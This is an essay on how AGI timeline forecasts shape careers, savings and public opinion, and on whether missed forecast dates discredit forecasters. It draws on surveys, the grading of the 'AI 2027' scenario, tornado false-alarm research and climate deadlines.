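People can't split their careers between early and late arrival of transformative AI the way funders can split their money. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for AGI, partly because AGI might arrive before 2030. That same month, its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued for that timeline in a guide on its website. Todd later wrote that many readers had accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but that the guide had in fact underestimated progress.

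The charity 80,000 Hours has not presented early dates as settled. Its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews the evidence that moved forecasts this year, but also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

How a person interprets a forecast can affect their career more than the forecast itself. Suppose a student could start useful work in 2027 or first spend five years on a doctorate, and only work done before AGI counts. Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. To match those figures, this example assumes that AGI arrives in 2029 with 25% probability, in 2033 with 25% and in 2045 with 50%.

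| AGI arrives | Probability | Years of work without a doctorate | Years of work after a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 2033 | 25% | 6 | 1 |
| 2045 | 50% | 18 | 13 |
| Average | | 11 | 6.75 |

The doctorate is worth doing if it makes each later year at least 1.6 times as useful (11/6.75). A student who used the same forecast but planned around its median of 2033 alone would think the doctorate had to make each later year six times as useful, and one who planned around 2029 would see no point in it.

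Careers can also influence forecasts. Cotra said in 2022 that most of her social group had accepted short timelines emotionally, and that this probably helped many of them justify having staked their careers on AI risk. She had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She also expected her new dates to change how she recruited people more than what she worked on, by making her "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency.

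Some students have changed their plans because they expect AGI soon. Forbes reported in August 2025 that one student, afraid they might not live to graduate because of AGI, had left MIT and gone to work for an AI safety organisation. Broader figures are harder to interpret. In a survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of the university computing departments that replied said undergraduate enrolment had fallen in autumn 2025. A weak market for junior programmers, or AI that already writes code, could have put students off even if they had no view on when AGI will arrive.

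### Saving, family plans and distress

Stories about people's private decisions come mostly from those who work on AI risk or follow it closely. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. By contrast, a June 2021 post that links to Cotra's draft is a request for standard advice on how to prepare financially for AGI.

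Economic theory allows for people who expect transformative AI soon to save either less or more. Someone who expects to be rich or dead by 2035 has little reason to save. The incentive is strong, however, for someone who expects to lose their job and live off investments. Knowing when a person expects transformative AI is therefore not enough to predict what they will do with their money.

In December 2022, Yudkowsky tweeted about whether a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten. He was partly joking, but a commenter on his 2025 post used the age at which such a child would start school to derive a median date of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. Parents could take such a remark more personally than a probability distribution, though the tweet doesn't show that anyone changed their plans because of it.

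Evidence of distress is often just as thin. Under Cotra's 2026 post, one reader asked the forum to add a "scared" reaction button, partly to gauge the community's emotional state. Researchers could gauge this much better by surveying the same people several times over a few years about their savings, plans for children, mental health and the date by which they expect transformative AI. A single survey would not be enough to show that early dates cause distress, because anxious people may be more inclined to believe them.

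### Menon and Zhang's experiment

Menon and Zhang's experiment with forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060 comes closest to testing how a date alone affects the public. In March 2024, participants read short texts in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

Everyone, including the control group, then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies including retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

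Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation, according to the abstract published by UC Merced. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for any policy.

UC Merced also reports that when each text was compared separately with the control group, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable. But the result doesn't show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did, since one effect can reach statistical significance while a similar one just misses it.

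The study was large enough to detect anchoring of the usual laboratory size. With about 610 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. The differences in the river-length and general-knowledge experiments described earlier were 1.18 and 0.67 standard deviations. An anchoring index of 0.36, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, would have put the expected dates of the 2026 and 2060 groups about 12 years apart, but Menon and Zhang found no meaningful change.

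People may not have anchored on the date because they weren't asked a comparison question. They also had little reason to defer to the experts, whose names and track records weren't given. Coordination was unlikely because the text gave readers no reason to think their employers or neighbours were planning around the same year.

The result is a limited guide to current public opinion. Respondents read one short text once, which is very different from hearing "2027" from newspapers, podcasts and colleagues for a year and a half. The survey took place before *AI 2027* was published and before AI agents could do a day's skilled work. The earliest date was almost two years away then and is now the current year. An average across all adults could also hide a strong effect on the few who follow AI closely.

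Information about a person's own job may matter more than a general forecast date for AI. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that American workers' perceived risk of losing their own jobs to automation affected their policy preferences and intentions at work.

### People who expect it never to happen

A published date can't easily move the estimate of someone who doesn't think the event will happen. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, out of a random sample of 4,046 they had invited. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

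| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI does all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

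More respondents expected an uncontrollable superintelligence at some point than expected AI that could do every job as well as a person. This is slightly odd and suggests that many had not thought about the two together. Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that their question about jobs resembles the wording that led AI researchers to answer 2116 rather than 2047. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

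American surveys from 2023 found much shorter timelines. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a median of only two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five until sentient AI. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the same research programme, also gives five years for human-level AI. Many respondents must therefore have thought that AI could have "general intelligence" well before it reached the human level. The gap between the countries may come more from such wording than from nationality. The American results may also help explain why Menon and Zhang's earliest date, 2026, had so little effect, since it would not have surprised people who already expected AGI by 2025.

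### Stories about AI without dates

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of a fictitious political statement about AI and automation, and the rest read no statement. None of the versions included dates.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. So a short text can change whether people want politicians to intervene, at least while they are taking the survey.

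The difference in study size may partly explain why a story's content appeared to matter and its date did not. Each of Battiston and colleagues' groups had more than four times as many people as each of Menon and Zhang's. On a yes-or-no question with similar answers, Menon and Zhang could reliably have detected only a difference of about 8 points or more between two dates, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as that of the pessimistic statement.

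Changing people's opinions did not lead to more political action either. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

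## What happens when a forecast date is missed

Elon Musk's date for AGI runs out this month, and several better-known dates fall in 2027. If those dates pass without AGI, the public may come to see the people who publicised them as the boy in the fable who cried wolf. The argument has three steps:

1. The public remembers the date.
2. When the date passes, the public takes this as proof that the forecast was wrong.
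3. People then discount later warnings, including correct ones.

### What a miss proves

In the earlier lognormal example, the forecaster gave AGI about a 13% chance of arriving in 2027, and so about a seven-in-eight chance of not arriving that year. If 2027 passed without AGI, that would be almost no evidence against this forecast, though it would prove wrong a forecaster who had been certain of 2027.

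Readers can learn more from a set of forecasts than from a single one. If a forecaster makes ten predictions with 90% confidence, about one should fail. If the 90% figures are right and the predictions are independent, five or more would fail only about 0.2% of the time. Predictions about AI usually aren't independent, because one slowdown can make most of them fail. Ten misses may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress, so it makes sense to measure that pace directly.

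### The grading of "AI 2027"

Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for their own scenario in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on about 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they thought these figures were a worse guide. In July they put the pace at about 75%. The August update from AI Futures Project gave 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

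These differences change the dates considerably. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The table shows this schedule stretched from a starting point of April 2025, when the scenario came out, assuming a constant pace.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
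| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The pace may not stay constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and they used their model to convert the 65% figure into forecasts of mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

The scenario's accuracy varied widely by metric. It predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion about four months late.

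The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly use the second figure, because readers saw that curve, but the first is a better test of the forecasters' reasoning.

By August the team had also dropped some older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. That removed the poor SWE-bench result, so part of the rise from 65% may reflect the change in metrics rather than faster progress. The least accurate remaining prediction was how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

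The graders wrote the scenario themselves, which gives them an interest in a good mark. But they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recalculate the averages. AI is behind the scenario in every version of the grading, but it is heading in much the same direction. Someone who asks only whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 will miss this.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

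A vaguer forecast is harder to grade. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to establish what would count as a miss. Anthropic had switched between "could" and "expect". It had also told the White House that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which Redwood Research took to imply a chance of perhaps 80% before January 2029. But Anthropic never gave a probability for early 2027. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic's was about 50%, and put its own at about 6%.

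How embarrassing a miss would be depends on the probability that Anthropic had in mind. Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic and Redwood Research are equally likely to be right, and early 2027 passes without powerful AI. If Anthropic meant a probability of p, the reader's confidence in its view should fall from 50% to (1 − p)/(1 − p + 0.94), where 0.94 is the probability of a miss on Redwood's view.

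| Probability Anthropic meant | Confidence in its view after a miss |
|---|---|
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 10% |

The event Amodei forecast was also vague. Redwood Research turned his description of Nobel-level AI into three abilities: running AI research with virtually no human help, doing nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or lab in most fields, and doing the vast majority of remote office jobs. Redwood would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. Even then, a company could be keeping such a system secret for a while.

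Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without saying whose code he meant. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, so the prediction was late, but probably not by many years.

To fill the gap, Redwood Research compressed the timetable of *AI 2027* so that it ended with powerful AI in March 2027. Anyone who expected that outcome should have expected something like this along the way:

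| Month in 2026 | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | One day of human work |
| June | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September | About 5 times | Many months |
| December | Research engineering fully automated | Virtually all |

Redwood Research itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row.

Progress seems to have fallen between Redwood Research's forecast and the timetable. Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speed-up was already more than Redwood Research had expected by December but well short of the timetable. Anthropic employees' April figure of 4, which was probably optimistic, would have put the company ahead of the timetable. Redwood Research had expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion by May 2027, but the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic passed that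 in July 2026.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic may point to even faster progress. Redwood Research had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's figures gives a speed-up of that size, which, taken literally, would put Anthropic ahead of the September row. But this conversion is very rough, and AI may be helping in other ways, such as choosing better experiments.

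Part of Amodei's description has come true, since AI has proved important unsolved theorems. But in November, Lifland and colleagues, who are among the more bullish forecasters, still placed AI that can replace the best human researchers in the future. Redwood Research had said it would raise its estimate for early 2027 to only about 15% even if AI kept to the timetable through June. A miss therefore still looks likely, though 6% now seems too low.

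Redwood Research also said that if progress was faster than it expected but slower than Anthropic's timetable, it would move its own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. If July 2027 comes without powerful AI, Anthropic will have been too optimistic, but many of its critics may have been further off in the other direction.

### Whether people remember the date

People who follow AI will probably remember 2027, since it is in the scenario's title and newspapers were already reporting delays in January 2026. The wider public may not, since the dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment made little impression.

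The forecasts people remember may be the least careful ones. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller online presence. They measured this by counting search results, which are only a rough guide to what people remember. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other people in less than half, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University summary.

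### Tornado warnings

Americans who live with tornadoes have much more experience of missed forecasts, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but they seem to underestimate how often this happens. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although the official rate in most of these areas was over 50%.

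In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found an even larger gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%.

Many people also forgive a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause. The second step of the cry wolf argument therefore fails for many people, at least with tornadoes.

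The evidence on the third step is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Casualty records can't show why, because nobody recorded whether the victims had ignored a warning.

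Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done. Their estimates imply that in a county where the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. But people's own impression of the rate did not predict what they did, which is hard to reconcile with a conscious loss of trust. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and the counties may have differed in ways the analysis missed.

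Lim and colleagues found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who pay close attention to warnings also notice the false alarms. But the study was not well suited to finding an effect of the real rate, because the counties didn't differ much. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm.

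Tornado forecasters can't solve the problem of false alarms simply by warning less often. They have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, and now miss more tornadoes and give people less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that reducing false alarms at the expense of notice wouldn't save lives. Missed tornadoes also damage trust in forecasters, according to *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), as cited by Lim and colleagues.

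On balance, a moderate cry wolf effect for tornadoes seems plausible, but it is a weak guide to AI. Responding to a tornado warning means spending a short time in a safe room, and people soon find out whether the tornado came. Responding to a warning about AGI may mean changing careers or passing a law, and most people will see only a few AGI forecast dates pass in their lives.

### Climate deadlines

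Warnings of climate catastrophe are a closer match. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 dated predictions going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had expired without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 were made without mentioning uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such a record undermines trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but they counted the forecasts and the search results for them and did not measure trust.

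A list like this is also bound to look bad because, as Rode points out, a truly apocalyptic forecast can only be observed to fail. If it came true, nobody would be around to record it. The same applies to forecasts that AI will kill everyone by some year, but not to forecasts of AGI itself, which people could see come true.

Another weakness of the climate forecasts was that the predicted catastrophe stayed about two decades away. Predictions made before 2000 put it 22 years away on average, and those made after 2000 put it 21 years away. The predicted date of AGI has not receded in this way so far. Metaculus forecasters' median date was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in February 2026.

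In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Headlines also reduced this range, 12 to 34 years away, to its early end, saying there were "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) warned that people would become cynical when 2030 came without a sudden, visible change, since most damage from warming is gradual or intermittent.

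They also feared politicians would find ways to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. A government could let temperatures exceed the limit for a while and count only the later date when they fell back below it, or cool the planet artificially without cutting emissions. An AI company facing a deadline for safety work could similarly redefine the system the deadline applied to.

This was a commentary rather than a study. Asayama and colleagues acknowledged that the deadline had helped to create a sense of urgency and may have drawn young people into the climate movement. Nobody can test their prediction about 2030 yet, but an earlier deadline has already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a 2017 essay in *Nature*, "Three years to safeguard our climate", in which seven prominent figures wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost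 unattainable" if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level. When such a deadline passes, people who repeated it have to either say that the goal is nearly lost, which discourages further effort, or admit that the date was less firm than it sounded.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) suggests that a missed date can make believers more committed. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover. They reported in the book that the believers kept their faith after the date passed and sought converts with new energy. The case became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the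 facts.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims were false. By this account, the group had been seeking converts well before December and dissolved soon after the date passed, and Martin took back the prophecy. The researchers also interfered heavily. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and others invented psychic messages. Paid observers and authors made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

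Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find the effect. A Baha'i group shrank and lost conviction after its predicted date failed, and Jehovah's Witnesses sought fewer converts after theirs. Kelly adds that scholars can more easily find the groups that survived a failed prophecy than those that collapsed, so the literature exaggerates how often groups survive.

The historian Aaron Gulyas doesn't fully accept the correction. He told The Debrief that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general, even though the flood never came, and that flaws in one study don't undermine the whole theory of cognitive dissonance. Either way, the case is poor evidence about AI forecasters. Martin named a day that she said extraterrestrials had given her, while Kokotajlo and Lifland have published probabilities and changed them repeatedly before the date arrived.

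### Dismissing a forecast too soon

The opposite mistake is to give up on a forecast that then turns out to be roughly right. Someone who read in January 2026 that the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later might have stopped paying attention to short timelines and missed the news in November that the team had returned to 2027.

How much a mistake matters depends on what people can do with the warning. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of sudden changes such as climate tipping points, makes this point about both false alarms and missed events. In the simplest case, preparing costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens, so preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the event is greater than C/L. With three false alarms for every real tornado, taking shelter is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than four times the trouble it causes.

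Suppose a ministry could train AI inspectors for €10 million and thereby prevent €200 million of harm if powerful AI arrives within two years. It should fund the training if the probability of that arrival is above 5%. If a missed forecast date lowers the ministry's estimate from 30% to 20%, it should still fund the training. If officials instead decide that the whole subject is discredited and lower their estimate to 2%, they will cancel the training, and the missed date will have done real damage. For a more expensive measure that needs a probability of 25%, the fall from 30% to 20% would be a good reason to cancel.

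If a ministry has its inspectors ready two years early, it wastes two years of salaries, but if they are two years late, it has to manage without them. This favours early warnings when the preparation is inexpensive and would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. It is a much weaker argument for giving up a doctorate or halting an industry, because a false alarm would also do serious harm.

Forecasters who don't warn of a disaster can also lose their reputations. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) lists headlines about the quality of forecasts, and most of them are about disasters that happened. Newspapers asked how economists had got the 2008 crisis so wrong and celebrated the few who had predicted it. CNN covered the trial of Italian scientists after the L'Aquila earthquake. The list was meant to illustrate a bias towards extreme events, so it is weak evidence of how often the press punishes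 false alarms.

### What forecasters can do before the date

Forecasters have to state most qualifications before a date is missed, because those added afterwards look like excuses. For example, a forecaster could write, "There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least one company will prefer its AI to its entire human research staff. Systems that a company uses only internally will count, and three named outside researchers will decide by March 2028 whether this has happened." If they decide that it has not, readers will know that the forecaster considered that outcome more likely than not.

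The forecaster could add checkpoints like Redwood Research's, so that people can learn whether the forecast is on course before its final date. It also helps to say beforehand how each result would change the forecast. Rode and Fischbeck recommend building a record by regularly making smaller, shorter-term predictions before asking people to believe big ones. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) supports this, concluding that trust depends partly on calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

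Scheduled revisions make a change of date look routine. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were planning quarterly updates and reminded readers that they had promised to move their dates "in both directions". The next update was delayed until August, partly because the team was busy with *AI 2040*, but it came out well before the forecast date.

Forecasters can also correct other people's shortened versions of their forecasts. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the "12 years" slogan openly, even at the risk of seeming political, because silence looked like agreement. The *AI 2027* team added its note about modal years only after the title had already had most of its effect on readers.

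If Rode and Fischbeck's finding carries over to AI, a forecast with a probability, a range and a list of conditions will reach fewer people than one that gives only a year. A team that wants both attention and a defensible record could leave the year out of the title and put the probability in the first sentence, where a journalist in a hurry is most likely to copy it.
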